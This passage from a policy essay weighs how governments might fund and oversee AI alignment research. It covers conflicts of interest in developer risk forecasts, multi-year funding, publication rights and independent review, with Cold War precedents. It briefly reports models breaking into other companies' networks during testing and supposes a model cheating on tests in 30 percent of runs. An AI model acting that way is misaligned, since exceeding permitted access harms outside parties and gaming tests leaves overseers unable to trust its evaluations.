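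The arrangement would be a bigger problem if CAISSI also awarded contracts. The president has already ordered every agency to stop using one developer's products. Officials who report to his staff would find it hard to give that developer a research contract, however good its proposal. They might also hesitate to report that a favored company had failed a milestone. CAISSI could still run the tests, because it has access to classified information about threats, but another body should choose the contractors and publish the results.

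### Should developers forecast their own risks?

Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in paying developers to write the risk forecasts under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. A developer could play down a danger that might delay a sale. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for companies to decide which life-or-death risks are acceptable. According to the AI Now Institute, she also doubted the companies' competence because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

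The reply is in the agreements, which describe developers as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. A company knows more than any outsider about a model it is still training, and the public learned of the break-ins because the companies disclosed them.

Missile defense provides examples for both sides. Bell judged the speed of its parallel computer more accurately than the outside experts who doubted it. But the president's scientific advisers recognized Safeguard's weaknesses months before Bell's executives took their doubts to the White House.

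An agency can use a developer's knowledge without relying on its word by paying for forecasts that outsiders can later check. Suppose it pays a developer to estimate, before training ends, how often the finished model will cheat on a certain kind of test. The developer predicts 5 percent, and outside testers later find cheating in 30 percent of runs. The agency learns about the model and also how far to trust the developer's next forecast. This works only for risks that someone can test within a year or two. Forecasts of rare disasters would still depend heavily on the judgment of people with a stake in the answer.

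The military already separates developing a model from evaluating its ordinary performance. Before the military uses a new version of Claude, cloud providers and the department test it, and Anthropic does not conduct or supervise the evaluation.

### Safeguards

Most of the obvious protections have some Cold War precedent, though not always an encouraging one:

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Cold War precedent |
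|---|---|---|
| A civilian sponsor | Military needs deciding every question | Weak. Defense-related agencies still dominated academic physics after Congress created the National Science Foundation |
| Several sponsors | One agency ending the work | Strong. The Air Force kept the Whirlwind computer going when the Navy planned to cut it |
| Multi-year funds | A yearly threat of cancellation | Weak. Whirlwind depended on annual budgets, and Bell's first missile defense study had funding for 18 months |
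| Publication rights | The sponsor or the company hiding a result | Mixed. The Pentagon exempted some fundamental research from review, but classified the laser |
| Outside review | The company or the sponsor judging its own project | Strong. The president's scientific advisers examined Safeguard |

A civilian sponsor would probably ask broader questions than the Pentagon, but it may be no safer from political pressure. Civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Anthropic within about a week of Trump's order in February 2026. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent the company stop-work orders.

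Several federal sponsors would not have helped much either. The Air Force could rescue Whirlwind because the Navy objected mainly to the cost and no president had told both services to stop. The government was partly divided in 2026. News reports in April indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, and in September the Pentagon had to reaffirm its ban after comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But a research team cannot plan three years of work around disagreements between officials. Sponsors who answer to different people offer better protection, and Britain's Alignment Project comes closer to this with its mix of public and private donors.

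A long contract is useful only if the sponsor cannot easily end it. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement lasted about eight months. Suppose an agency promises $30 million over three years and pays $10 million a year. If it dislikes the first year's findings, it can withhold the remaining $20 million. Depositing the full sum with an independent foundation at the start would prevent this. The foundation would release each payment once reviewers confirmed that the team had done the work. However, this arrangement would also make bad projects, such as TRW's laser, harder to stop.

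Contracts should set a deadline for objections to publication, and the decision about secrecy should come earlier than it did for the laser. An alignment contract could require the agency to decide on classification before work begins, and let the researchers publish unless the agency or the developer objects within 60 days. Some findings, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards, should stay private until developers have fixed the problem, but the reviewers should still see them immediately.

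Outside review is the most useful of these protections for the assessment itself, but reviewers need independence too. President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, after scientists who had served on it publicly opposed his missile defense and supersonic airliner plans. CAISI is also vulnerable, because Congress has not yet established it permanently in law. A review board for alignment contracts would need its own budget, fixed terms for its members and a legal right to publish without permission from the White House, the sponsoring agency or the developer.
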